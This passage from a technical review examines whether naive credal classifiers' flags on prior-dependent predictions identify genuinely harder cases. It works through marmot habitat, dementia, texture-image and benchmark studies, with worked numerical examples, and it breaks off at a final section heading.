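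Corani and Mignatti trained the classifiers on sets of 30 to 1,500 cells. For each size, they drew 30 training sets at random and tested each time on 1,000 other cells. They kept the share of cells with burrows constant, so each test set had about 46 such cells and a training set of 30 had only one or two. The credal classifier flagged between 2% and 8% of the test cells, and fewer as the training set grew. Ordinary averaging was right on over 90% of the unflagged cells and on 60% of the flagged ones, compared with 52% in the benchmark experiment of Corani and Antonucci.

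With 20 to 80 flagged cells per test set, the sampling error on the 60% is 5 to 11 percentage points in a single repetition, but much less over 30. Training and test cells also come from the same hillsides, which is a more serious limitation. A circle of two hectares covers about 200 cells, so neighbouring cells have almost the same covariates. In the largest experiments, a typical test cell had about 30 training cells within its circle. The results therefore describe predictions for unsurveyed spots in a partly surveyed valley, and a different valley would be a harder test.

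### Three sets of priors, one of them from experts

Using a single θ for all covariates is a strong restriction, because it makes altitude and curvature equally likely to matter before any data are seen. Corani and Mignatti therefore tried a second version, which gives each covariate its own prior probability, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. The second version includes every prior in the single-θ version and many more, so it must flag every cell that the single-θ version flags.

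For a third version, they interviewed two scientists who had published on the species and a master's student who had helped collect the data. Each gave a probability, or a range of probabilities, that a covariate matters. The credal set uses the full span of their answers. The table shows these spans and the probability, after training on all 9,429 cells, that each covariate belongs in the model.

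| Covariate | Experts' prior range | After the data, shared θ | After the data, separate θ | After the data, expert ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.80–0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope | 0.05–0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Northitude | 0.60–0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eastitude | 0.05–0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soil cover | 0.70–0.95 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.55–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Curvature | 0.05–0.60 | 0.00–0.27 | 0.00–0.39 | 0.00–0.03 |

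The experts disagreed most about slope. One put the prior probability that it belongs in the model at 0.50, another at 0.70 to 0.95, and the third at 0.05 to 0.10. The credal set keeps this disagreement, whereas a single prior at the midpoint of the span would be 0.50, the same as if all three had been indifferent. With this much data, slope belongs in the model under every prior in all three sets. Only the conclusions about soil cover and curvature still depend on the prior, and using the experts' ranges nearly removes that dependence too.

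The version with separate probabilities flagged the most cells, the expert version far fewer, and the shared version the fewest. Model averaging with a prior at the midpoints of the experts' ranges was right on about 60% of the cells that the expert version flagged, which is similar to the result for the shared version.

For the version with separate probabilities, Corani and Mignatti report about 70% accuracy on the "prior-independent" instances, that is, the unflagged ones. This is almost certainly a slip for "prior-dependent". They say the figure is higher than in the shared version, where accuracy on unflagged cells was already above 90%, and they attribute the increase to the larger number of flags. The literal reading is also hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy, which was never below 93%. If accuracy on the unflagged cells were 70%, the classifier would have to flag more than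 three quarters of the valley, even if model averaging were right on every flagged cell.

If the 70% refers to flagged cells, it also helps to explain how the versions ranked on the two scores that give a correct pair of classes 0.65 or 0.8 of a point. At 0.65, the shared version came first and the one with separate probabilities came last. A pair scores more than the 0.60 that a single answer averages on the shared version's flagged cells, but less than the 0.70 it would average on the other's. At 0.8, a pair scores more than a single answer in both cases, and the version with separate probabilities came first except with the smallest training sets. The wider set of priors flags more cells, but the additional ones are easier, so each flag is weaker evidence that a single answer would be wrong. Corani and Mignatti found it puzzling that the expert version never ranked first.

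### What 60% means when burrows are rare

Predicting "absent" for every cell in this valley is right 95.4% of the time. Model averaging was right between 93% and 97% of the time, depending on the size of the training set, so at its worst it did less well than always predicting "absent". Corani and Mignatti warn that unequal classes can inflate accuracy in this way, and they also report a measure that avoids the problem. It is the chance that the model gives a random cell with a burrow a higher probability of presence than a random cell without one. This chance was generally above 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5, so the model does distinguish good burrow sites from bad ones, although its accuracy barely reflects this.

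The same inflation affects the accuracy on unflagged cells. The odds against a burrow in an average cell are about 21 to 1. The classifier flags a cell only if the terrain raises the probability of a burrow to one half or more under at least one prior, so the flagged cells are probably among the best burrow sites in the valley. Most unflagged cells are poor sites, where predicting "absent" is nearly always right.

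**A large drop can therefore appear even when no prediction depends on the prior.** Suppose a model gives the true chance of a burrow in each of 1,000 cells. The chance is 2% in 950 of them and 54% in the other 50, which gives 46 burrows on average. The model predicts "absent" for the 950 cells, with 98% accuracy, and "present" for the 50, with 54% accuracy. Any method that picked out those 50 cells would show a 44-point drop in accuracy, even though the model's probabilities are already correct.

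The marmot result could be partly of this kind. If the true chance of a burrow in a cell is between 40% and 60%, no classifier can expect to be right more than 60% of the time there. An accuracy of 60% on flagged cells could mean that the training data were too scarce to rank the two classes, or that the flagged cells were borderline habitat. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing flagged and unflagged cells to which model averaging gives the same probability. Corani and Mignatti write that such doubtful cases are hard to identify from the probabilities alone, and cite earlier experiments, including their own first ones on the marmots, but the 60% accuracy does not by itself show this.

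They also describe model averaging as almost a random guesser on the flagged cells. Random guessing is an odd baseline here, because an ecologist with no model would answer "absent" for every cell. With 80 flagged cells and 46 burrow cells in the test set, at least 34 flagged cells are empty, so "absent" would be right on at least 42% of them. It would do better than model averaging if fewer than 32 of the flagged cells had burrows, which is quite possible.

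These accuracies also give a rough estimate of the share of mistakes that are flagged. An accuracy of 93% means 70 mistakes per 1,000 test cells, and 97% means 30. The lowest accuracy probably goes with the highest rate of flags, since both are typical of small training sets. If so, about 32 of the 70 mistakes (46%) fall on flagged cells at the lowest accuracy, and 8 of the 30 (27%) at the highest. The remaining 22 to 38 mistakes come without a warning. Many are presumably burrows in unpromising places, where the classifier confidently predicts "absent". Corani and Mignatti note that missing a burrow is likely to be much worse than a false alarm, and that no existing score for credal classifiers allowed for this difference.

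The cutoff of one half causes part of the difficulty. A cell with a 30% chance of a burrow is more than six times as likely as an average one to contain a burrow, but if its whole interval runs from 20% to 40%, the classifier returns "absent" without a flag. One remedy is to move the cutoff. *Dynamic classification using credible intervals in longitudinal discriminant analysis* (2017) uses a cutoff of 0.83 for 1,685 patients, of whom 1,510 went into remission and 175 had a refractory condition (one that resisted treatment). Without the option to abstain, the method misclassifies 12 of the refractory patients (7%) and 126 of the others (8%), so the error rates are similar in the two groups.

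The method then uses credible intervals to decide which patients to leave unclassified. These intervals express the uncertainty about a patient's probability under a single prior, whereas a credal classifier gets its interval by varying the prior. With 90%, 95% or 99% intervals, the number of errors fell in both groups because some of the patients the method had misclassified were now left unclassified. This did not hold with 50% intervals. However, fewer errors are to be expected when the method classifies fewer patients, and a drop in accuracy would require the unclassified patients to have a higher error rate than the rest.

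### Farming and land cover

Zaffalon studied an agricultural data set in *Credal Classification for Mining Environmental Data* (2002) and extended the work in *Credible classification for environmental problems* (2005). He found that the usual priors for representing ignorance had an "overwhelming weight" compared with the information in the data and led to overconfident predictions.

A prior meant to express ignorance can outweigh the data. Suppose a feature has 20 possible values and a class has five training cases, all with the same value. The Laplace estimator adds one imaginary case for each possible value, so four fifths of the cases behind its estimate are imaginary. It estimates the frequency of the observed value at 6/25, or 24%. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives an interval from 5/6 to 1, or 83% to 100%, which is much closer to the 100% frequency in the real cases.

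This is evidence for the mechanism behind the flag, from a kind of data in which small samples are common. Zaffalon concludes that ignorance may make a credal classifier's predictions less informative but not less credible. Neither point shows that accuracy drops, because a prior can outweigh the data and still happen to favour the right class.

Land-cover mapping offers indirect evidence that predictions sensitive to the prior are more often wrong. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Dynamic Classifier Selection Approach for Hyperspectral Images*, used aerial images that record well over a hundred wavelengths per pixel. One naive Bayes classifier predicted each pixel's land cover from its spectrum, and another from the spatial pattern around it. For each pixel and classifier, they computed how large s could become before the corresponding naive credal classifier returned more than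 one class. Their simplest rule uses the prediction of the classifier with the higher limit on s.

On an urban image, this rule was more accurate than either of the classifiers it chose between. A more elaborate rule, which also uses how often each classifier was right on training pixels with similar tolerances, was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the spectral classifier and 5 more than the spatial one. The simple rule would probably not help if sensitivity to the prior were unrelated to errors. But the gain does not measure the accuracy drop, because the rule compares two classifiers on the same pixel, while the drop compares different cases under one classifier.

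Li and colleagues also deliberately mislabeled some of the training pixels in an image of farmland in California's Salinas Valley. With more wrong labels, fewer pixels tolerated any given s, so the credal classifier would flag more pixels at the same s. This is useful for environmental data, where people often label training cases by hand and make mistakes, though the flag does not show which labels are wrong.

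### Dementia and tissue slides

In medicine, the main early application is a diagnostic tool for dementia, which Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini presented in *Credal Classification for Dementia Screening* (2001) and *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (2003). It applies the naive credal classifier to results from the Cognitive Drug Research system, a computerised set of cognitive tests, though many of the results were missing. The 2003 article reports up to 95% correct predictions and says that the tool was also very effective at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies.

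This figure describes the credal tool at its best and doesn't show how accurate naive Bayes is on the flagged patients. Suppose the tool gives a single diagnosis to 80 of 100 patients and is right about 76 of them, or 95%. Naive Bayes could be right about 5 of the 20 flagged patients or about 19. Corani and Zaffalon cite the agricultural and dementia studies as real-world cases in which the naive credal classifier showed "excellent accuracy", which is also a claim about the credal classifier.

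The dementia flags also had more than one possible cause. According to Corani and Zaffalon, the original naive credal classifier considered every way of filling in missing training data, as well as every prior in its set. A patient could therefore receive several diagnoses because earlier patients' missing test results left the ranking of diagnoses undecided. Even if the dementia study had measured a drop, it would not be directly comparable with the one in the marmot study, where only the prior over the models varied.

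*Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* (2008), an overview of methods for gene-activity data, mentions the dementia work as an application of credal classification. It also describes a simpler approach, in which a classifier outputs "in doubt" when its probability, say 51%, is too close to the threshold. A clinic could add that option to an existing precise classifier without a set of priors.

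More recent medical work tests neural networks under harder conditions. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies an ensemble of networks to Camelyon17, a collection of images of breast lymph node tissue from five Dutch medical centres. The task is to detect whether a small piece of an image contains tumour. The experiment tests selective classification, in which a model classifies only the cases it is most certain about.

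All the training images came from three centres that used the same make of scanner, and all the test images came from two other centres with scanners of two other makes. The marmot experiment had no comparable change between training and testing. A hospital that buys a classifier may likewise have scanners and patients that differ from those in the training data. A flag that works on random test cases from a familiar source could fail at that hospital, because a model can be wrong about an unfamiliar image even when every distribution in its credal set favours the same class.

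## Why are flagged instances harder, and which hard instances go unflagged?

A credal classifier flags an instance when its training data do not settle which class is more probable. Naive Bayes does badly on such instances either because its choice depends on an arbitrary prior or because the classes are almost equally probable, so any choice is close to a guess. On many other hard instances, the data do settle which class is more probable, but that class is still wrong 30% or 40% of the time. The credal classifier returns a single class for these instances. It also flags fewer instances as the training set grows, whether or not errors become rarer too.

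### How an interval comes to contain one half

The calculation is simplest for a classifier that uses only the training cases whose features exactly match those of the new instance. If n of the N matching cases belong to a class, the imprecise Dirichlet model puts the probability of that class between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). With two classes, this interval contains one half exactly when the more common class has at most s more cases than the other. With s = 1, the classifier therefore flags an instance only if the two classes are tied or differ by one case.

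This can happen in two different situations. If there are two matching cases, one from each class, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.67, which is wide because the data are scarce. If there are 100 matching cases, 50 from each class, the data are plentiful and the interval runs only from 0.495 to 0.505. It contains one half only because it is centred there.

When the centre is near one half, part of the accuracy drop is automatic, as in the example of the 1,000 marmot cells. A calibrated classifier, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, is correct only about half the time there. If its top probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and a credal classifier flags everything below 55%, the flagged tenth has an accuracy of 52.5% and the rest 77.5%. This drop of 25 percentage points occurs without using any information about how much data lies behind each prediction.

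Corani and Zaffalon also write that if the naive credal classifier's intervals all had the same width, naive Bayes could reproduce its behaviour by requiring a probability higher than one half. In practice, the width varies with the amount of relevant data. In their spambase data, which had 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier returned a single class for about 40% of the instances to which naive Bayes gave a probability of only 50% to 55%, because its intervals for these near-ties were narrow enough to exclude one half.

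Scarce data can also cause a drop in accuracy where the classes hardly overlap. Suppose that 90% of all cases like the new one belong to class 1, but the training set contains only two such cases. There is an 18% chance that the two belong to different classes. If they do, the credal classifier flags the instance, and a precise classifier that breaks the tie at random is right half the time. If they belong to the same class, the precise classifier is right 89% of the time. More training data would raise its accuracy to 90% in both situations, so the 39-point drop comes entirely from the shortage of data.

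With three matching cases the effect is much smaller. When they split two to one, the majority class is still the more probable one nine times in ten, so accuracy is 82% on the flagged instances and 90% on the others. It is therefore hard to tell how much scarcity contributes to a drop measured on real data from the size of the drop alone.

### Ignorance and overlapping classes

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from too little knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the question about the word, while no amount of study settles the toss of a fair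 coin. In classification, aleatoric uncertainty arises where the classes overlap, so that cases with identical features belong to different classes.

The flag treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose 60 of the 100 cases matching an instance belong to class 1. With s = 1, the probability of class 1 lies between 60/101 and 61/101, or 0.594 and 0.604. The credal classifier returns class 1 without a flag, although we should expect it to be wrong about 40% of the time. If another instance has only 3 matching cases and 2 belong to class 1, the probability lies between 2/4 and 3/4, or 0.50 and 0.75, and the classifier returns both classes.

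The 2-of-3 case is borderline because one end of its interval is exactly one half. For one class to dominate another, Corani and Zaffalon require the smallest ratio between their probabilities to be strictly greater than 1, so their rule flags this case. Moral-García and colleagues let one class dominate another even if the two are equally probable, so their rule would not flag it.

The next table shows how the probability that the credal classifier flags an instance depends on how often the more likely class really occurs and how many matching cases the training set contains. It assumes s = 1 and the strict rule.

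| True frequency of the likelier class | Unavoidable errors | 3 matching cases | 11 matching cases | 101 matching cases | 1,001 matching cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 45% | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 40% | 72% | 37% | 2% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 0.3% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

**With enough data, the credal classifier stops flagging instances where the classes overlap, but the errors from that overlap remain.** When one class has a true frequency of 60%, the classifier flags 72% of instances with three matching cases and almost none with a thousand. Even the best possible classifier would get 40% of these instances wrong. Flags also become rare when the classes are exactly balanced, because one class soon leads by more than one case by chance. With 101 matching cases, the classifier gives a single answer for 84% of these balanced instances, and each answer has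 a 50% chance of being wrong.

Raising s does not solve this problem, because the classifier compares s with the lead in number of cases, regardless of the total. In the 60-of-100 example, the more common class leads by 20 cases, so the classifier would flag the instance only if s were at least 20, which is ten or twenty times what Walley suggested. It would then also flag an instance with 20 matching cases that all belong to the same class.

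An instance with few matching training cases can also go unflagged. If there are only two matching cases and both belong to class 1, the interval with s = 1 runs from 0.67 to 1. It is as wide as the interval for one case from each class, but it lies entirely above one half, so the credal classifier returns only class 1. When the classes are equally likely, two matching cases agree half the time, and the classifier then returns a single class based on only two cases. It therefore flags epistemic uncertainty only where that uncertainty could change the answer.

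Corani and Antonucci compare credal classifiers with a reject option, which refuses to classify an instance whose top probability falls below a threshold. They note that on a very large data set, a credal classifier will mostly return a single class, while a reject option may still refuse many instances. They suggest combining the two by also rejecting an instance when the *lower* probability of its most probable class is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the combined rule would reject the 60-of-100 instance, whose lower probability is 0.594, and an instance with 3 of 4 matching cases, whose lower probability is 0.6. They left testing this rule to future work.

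The rule would not show what to do about a rejected instance. More training cases would help with the 3-of-4 instance but not with the 60-of-100 one, which needs a new feature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when described by one feature and separate completely when a second is added. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on the features available. Adding a feature also turns some of the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features needs more data to fit.

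### Texture images with less data and less detail

In *Robust Texture Recognition Using Credal Classifiers*, Corani, Giusti and colleagues (2010) tested both kinds of difficulty on the same 4,500 images, which show 24 textures from a standard collection. Their method compares the brightness of each pixel with that of 16 points on a small circle around it and assigns the pattern to one of 18 types. An image's features are the shares of its pixels that belong to each type. They trained naive Bayes and the naive credal classifier on these features and tested them with ten runs of tenfold cross-validation.

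On the original images, naive Bayes was right about 92% of the time, close to the 92.5% accuracy of a support vector machine, a stronger standard method. The credal classifier flagged about 5% of the images. Naive Bayes was right on 56% of these and 94% of the others. For the flagged images, the credal classifier returned 2.5 classes on average, and these included the true class about 85% of the time.

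On flagged images, naive Bayes is right 56% of the time, while a random pick from the returned classes would be right about 34% of the time. Corani and colleagues' figures therefore do not support their description of naive Bayes as "almost randomly guessing" among those classes. Of every 1,000 images, naive Bayes misclassifies about 79, of which about 22 (28%) are flagged.

Some predictions depend on the prior even with 4,500 images, because the classifier has many frequencies to estimate. It divides each feature into about ten ranges and must estimate how often each range occurs in each of the 24 classes. That makes about 240 frequencies per feature, estimated from fewer than 190 images per class. Some ranges hardly ever occur in some classes, so those estimates depend heavily on the prior. If a range never occurs in a class, that class cannot dominate any other for an image in that range.

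To study the effect of scarce data, Corani and colleagues drew smaller data sets of 50 to 1,000 images, keeping the class proportions. With 50 images, or about two per class, the credal classifier flagged 79% of images and returned 13 classes on average. With 100 images, it flagged 33% and returned 7 classes. Naive Bayes remained reliable on the unflagged images at every size but was much less accurate on the flagged ones. The flag is therefore highly sensitive to difficulty caused by a lack of training cases.

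They also kept all 4,500 images but cut each one down, in the extreme case from 128 by 128 pixels to 16 by 16. The training set still has as many images per class, but each image's features now come from 256 pixels instead of 16,384, so the features vary much more between images of the same texture, and the classes overlap. Both classifiers' accuracy on unflagged images fell from 93% to 32%, while the share of images flagged rose only to 18%.

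At that size, 56 of every 100 images are both misclassified and unflagged. Even if naive Bayes misclassified all 18 flagged images, flagging would catch only 24% of its errors. Someone who trusted the unflagged predictions would be wrong about two times in three. Guessing among 24 textures would be right only 4% of the time, so naive Bayes does get some information from the tiny patches, but an accuracy of 32% is useless for most purposes.

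Adding noise to the images had a similar effect. As the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 6 (no added noise) to 0.12, accuracy on unflagged images fell from 92% to 28%, while the share of flagged images rose from 8% to 23%. By the same calculation, at most 29% of the errors under the heaviest noise could have been on flagged images.

Corani and colleagues point out that nothing in the design of the credal classifier makes it return more classes for noisy images. They suggest that naive Bayes computes less extreme probabilities when images are noisy or small, and that such predictions are more likely to depend on the prior. In terms of intervals, this means the centres move towards one half, and some intervals then contain one half even though the amount of training data has not changed. This would explain why the share of flagged images rises, and why it rises so much less than the error rate.

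Corani and colleagues blurred both the training and the test images, so the classifier could learn what blurred textures look like. Even at the strongest setting, the overall accuracy of naive Bayes fell only from 92% to 88%, and the share of flagged images stayed at about 5%. But they report that a classifier trained on sharp images quickly loses accuracy on blurred ones.

### When every distribution in the set is wrong

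A credal classifier cannot detect an error shared by all the distributions it compares, and the blurred images are one example of this problem. Detavernier and De Bock list several reasons why a learned distribution may differ from the true one, including the choice of model, randomness in training and a shift in the data. A single-class prediction is robust only to the changes that the credal set covers. If the set comes from varying the prior, the prediction may still depend on the model's other assumptions.

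For the naive credal classifier, one of these is the assumption that features are independent within each class. An invented example shows how this assumption can produce a confident error. Two classes have 100 training cases each. The observed value of feature A occurs in 60 cases of class 1 and 40 of class 2, and that of feature B in 20 cases of class 1 and 60 of class 2. If the features are independent within each class, the odds of class 1 to class 2 are 60 × 20 to 40 × 60, so class 2 is twice as likely.

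Now suppose that ten sensors all record feature A and always agree. Together they provide no more information than one sensor, but naive Bayes treats them as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times instead of once. It predicts class 1 with a probability of about 95%, but the true probability is one third. The naive credal classifier with s = 1 makes the same mistake under every prior, so it puts the probability of class 1 between 94.2% and 95.6% and does not flag these instances. Both classifiers are wrong on two thirds of them. More training data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

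Correlated features have a milder version of the same effect as exact copies, which are rare in real data. Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011) note in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier* that naive Bayes is more overconfident when there are many features. An excessive probability moves the whole interval away from one half, so it can also prevent the credal classifier from flagging instances that a better model would flag.

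Bayesian models and ensembles of neural networks, which represent epistemic uncertainty by a distribution over possible predictions, have the same limitation. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such methods are "fundamentally incomplete" because the spread of the predictions cannot include their common bias. That bias is the systematic gap between the average prediction and the truth, so measuring it would require knowing the truth.

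In one of their examples, an ensemble must learn a curve that oscillates steeply on the left, where the data have almost no noise. The training method penalises complicated curves, so the networks all smooth over the oscillations. Because their predictions agree, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stays low where the predictions are worst. The ensemble treats the misfit as noise, so its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is too high. The example involves regression rather than classification and does not use credal sets, but the same reasoning applies to a set of classifiers that share a wrong assumption.

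*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that such methods can still be trusted locally if they satisfy a condition called epistemic calibration. But the paper measures bias differently and proves that a model satisfying this condition cannot express bias through the spread of its predictions. It therefore gives no reason to expect a false independence assumption to widen a credal classifier's intervals.

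A shift in the data can cause errors even if the classifier's model is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses. The tosses give an estimate and a sensible interval, but both are useless if someone then swaps the coin. *Robustness quantification*, a 2025 paper on judging the reliability of individual predictions, describes such a shift as a mixture in which a share γ of the training distribution comes from a different source and the rest from the test distribution.

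Suppose that γ is one half, and that class 1 accounts for 80% of the matching cases from the other source but only 40% of those the classifier will be used on. If matching cases are equally common in both, about 60 of the 100 in the training set will belong to class 1. The interval is again 0.594 to 0.604, so the credal classifier returns class 1 without flagging the case. It will be wrong about 60% of the time, and returning class 2 for these cases would be better.

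### The same instance with and without a flag

Whether an instance is flagged also depends on choices unrelated to how hard it is, most obviously the value of s. An instance with 3 of 4 matching cases in class 1 gets a single class at s = 1 and two classes at s = 2, and both values are within the range Walley suggested. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, a study in which each case can have several labels, tried values from 0 to 5.5. At s = 0, the naive credal classifier reduces to an ordinary naive Bayes classifier based on raw frequencies.

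*Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) reports that the useful value of s differed between data sets. When some training labels were missing, s = 0.5 was enough to improve the remaining predictions on a data set of music labelled by emotion, but on a yeast data set any gain required a much larger s. So there is no reason to think s = 1 makes the flag equally informative on every data set.

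The shape of the credal set also affects which instances are flagged. Antonucci and colleagues describe a method, studied by Corani and Benavoli (2010) in *Restricting the IDM for Classification*, that excludes the most extreme priors by mixing every prior in the set with a uniform one. No class can then receive all of the imaginary cases or none of them. If the uniform prior has a weight of 10% and there are two classes, each class receives between 5% and 95% of the imaginary cases. With s = 1, the interval for the 2-of-3 instance shrinks from 0.50–0.75 to 0.51–0.74, and the instance is no longer flagged. An instance with a single matching case also loses its flag, though few people would consider one case enough evidence.

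Antonucci and colleagues also built a naive credal classifier without a set of priors. It keeps every naive Bayes model under which the training data and the new instance's features, taken together, are not too improbable compared with the best model. When they set the cutoff so that this classifier returned single classes about as often as the original, the two classified instances almost identically. Both keep the independence assumption and use the same counts, so their agreement does not show that the flagged instances are the truly hard ones.

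Differences are larger when the underlying models or the source of the doubt change. For example, Corani and Antonucci's two ensembles flagged 6% and 1% of the same set of instances. The ensemble that flagged 6% returned single classes more often on larger data sets, with a correlation of 0.3, while the other's rate hardly varied across data sets.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate how the choice of model affects uncertainty with an example in which the positive cases lie inside a rectangle. If the sides of the rectangle must be horizontal and vertical, the training data determine the class of two of three new points. If the rectangle may also be tilted, all three points become uncertain, because more rectangles fit the same training data. The stricter assumption gives more single answers, but whether they deserve more trust depends on whether the true rectangle is upright.

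## Does the flag add anything to the classifier's own probability?

The flag adds something, though probably less than the accuracy drop suggests. Corani and Zaffalon found that when naive Bayes gave a probability above 90%, it was right on 94% of the unflagged instances and only 54% of the flagged ones. But naive Bayes gives many predictions a probability close to 100%, so "above 90%" covers very different cases. Experiments with other models have used a credal signal and an ordinary one to set aside equal numbers of instances, and have mostly found the two about equally good.

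The rival explanation is that a user could get the same warning by setting aside every naive Bayes prediction below, say, 70%.

### When a cutoff would do the same job

With two classes, let p be the probability that naive Bayes gives its chosen class, and d the distance from p down to the lower end of the credal classifier's interval for that class. The credal classifier flags the instance if d is at least p − ½. If d were 0.10 for every instance, it would flag exactly the instances with p at or below 60%, as would naive Bayes with a cutoff at 60%. Corani and Zaffalon call this equal-width case "quite trivial". The flag can add information only if d varies between instances and that variation is related to errors.

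*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) proposes a graded score that helps show where the two signals differ. If the interval for one of two classes runs from a to b, the score is the smaller of 1 − a and b. It is at least one half exactly when the interval contains one half, so the flag is equivalent to a cutoff on the score. The score also equals 1 minus the larger of the two classes' lower probabilities, so ranking instances by the score is the same as ranking them by that lower probability. Corani and Antonucci's untested rule for combining flags with a reject option would rank them the same way.

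In the earlier example, one instance had 60 of 100 matching cases in class 1 and the other had 3 of 4. The credal score marks them as almost equally doubtful, because their lower probabilities are 0.594 and 0.600. Their Laplace estimates are 59.8% and 66.7%, so an ordinary ranking rates the second prediction as clearly safer. But smoothing has already lowered the second estimate from 75% to 66.7% because there are only four cases. An ordinary smoothed probability therefore already reflects some of the scarcity of data, so the credal score adds less. In naive Bayes, this moderating effect tends to disappear when the classifier multiplies the estimates for many features.

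### Accuracy within bands of probability

Corani and Zaffalon tested the rival explanation that the flag only repeats the classifier's own probability. They sorted instances into bands by the probability that naive Bayes gave its chosen class (50% to 55%, 55% to 60% and so on), then compared its accuracy on flagged and unflagged instances within each band. If the flag added nothing to the probability, the two accuracies would be about the same.

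The first experiment used spect, a dataset with two classes and 267 cases. The classifiers trained on only 67 of them, so that the prior would have a visible effect, and were tested on the other 200, in 100 repetitions with different values deleted. The credal classifier flagged every instance where naive Bayes gave its prediction a probability below 75%. Naive Bayes was right on about half of these, no better than chance, even though its stated probability could be as high as 70%.

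This is striking evidence of overconfidence, but it does not favour the flag over a cutoff. Every instance below 75% was flagged, so a cutoff at 75% would have set aside the same ones. The bands above 80% are more informative. There, the credal classifier returned a single class much more often, and naive Bayes was far less accurate on the instances that were still flagged than on the others. Some of those flagged instances were above 85%. Every repetition used the same 200 test cases, though, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

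With two classes, naive Bayes can still beat chance on flagged instances. In *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011) generated artificial data with two classes and ten binary features. Naive Bayes was right on 64% of the flagged instances after training on 25 cases, and on 54% after training on 100. On the kr-kp dataset, with training sets of 5 to 150 cases, it was right on 59% to 65% of them. Its choices on these instances still contained some information, which the credal classifier discards when it returns both classes.

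On spambase, a cutoff at 55% would set aside all the near-ties, while the credal classifier flags only about 60% of them. Leaving the rest unflagged is hardly an advantage if naive Bayes's probabilities for near-ties are roughly right, because it then gets almost half of the unflagged ones wrong too.

Finally, Corani and Zaffalon pooled the predictions from all 18 benchmark data sets. They left out predictions with a top probability below 55%, because with more than two classes that probability does not show which instances are doubtful. With four classes, for example, the top probability in a near tie could be 40.5% (followed by 40%, 15% and 4.5%) or 25.5% (followed by 25%, 25% and 24.5%). In the bands they kept, naive Bayes was clearly less accurate on the flagged instances, especially above 70%.

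The 94% and 54% come from this pooled analysis, in which 62% of predictions had a probability above 90% and the credal classifier flagged 1.5% of those. Out of 10,000 instances, 6,200 would have predictions above 90%, and 93 of these would be flagged. Naive Bayes would get about 43 of the 93 flagged instances wrong, and about 366 of the 6,107 unflagged ones. A user who trusted every prediction above 90% would accept all 409 errors, of which roughly one in ten would be flagged.

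Corani and colleagues report a similar count for the texture experiment, where the credal classifier flagged about 2% of the images to which naive Bayes gave a probability above 95%. So the flag again differs from a cutoff, but the count doesn't show whether naive Bayes was wrong on those images. Corani and colleagues also argue that a reject option would be ineffective because most of the probabilities exceed 95%. This is a good argument against a 95% cutoff, but a user could set a higher one, such as 99.99%.

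### What a probability above 90% means

The overconfidence of naive Bayes is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because each feature then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 0.2 at 55%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. On this scale, the band from 50% to 55% is 0.2 units wide, and the band above 90% has no upper limit.

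The credal classifier flags an instance only if some prior in the credal set moves its log-odds to zero. Other things being equal, this is much easier from 2.2 than from 9.2. The flagged instances above 90% may therefore lie mostly close to 90%, where naive Bayes probably makes more mistakes anyway.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that naive Bayes makes 1,000 predictions with a probability above 90%. It is right on 72% of the 200 predictions between 90% and 99%, and on 99.5% of the 800 above 99%, which gives 94% overall. If 15 flags fall at random among the 200, accuracy is about 72% on the flagged instances and 94% on the rest. That is a drop of 22 points, even though the flag adds no information beyond the exact probability. To explain the whole drop that Corani and Zaffalon found, naive Bayes would have to be right only 54% of the time on instances with probabilities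 just above 90%. That is possible, since on the spect data set it was right about half the time at stated probabilities of up to 75%.

Zero counts can have the opposite effect, because a class with a zero count for an observed value cannot dominate any other. For example, a data set might have nine features and two classes with ten training cases each. For eight of the features, the observed value occurs in nine cases of class 1 and one case of class 2. For the ninth, it occurs in none of class 1 and one of class 2. Naive Bayes with the Laplace estimator gives odds of 5⁸ × ½, or about 195,000 to 1, in favour of class 1. This is a probability of 99.9995%, but the credal classifier still returns both classes.

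No ordinary cutoff would set this instance aside, so the flag differs from the probability here, but it is not obviously a better guide. With the other estimates unchanged, class 2 overtakes class 1 only if the true frequency of the ninth value in class 1 is below about 1 in 2.3 million. We can't tell from a single average for everything above 90% how many flags are like this one and how many are close to 90%.

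Pooling the data sets may also inflate the 40-point gap. The credal classifier flags far more instances in letter than in spambase, and naive Bayes does worse on letter even on unflagged instances. If harder data sets such as letter supply most of the flags above 90%, part of the gap reflects differences between data sets, because a probability of 95% may correspond to different accuracy on each.

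### What would settle the question

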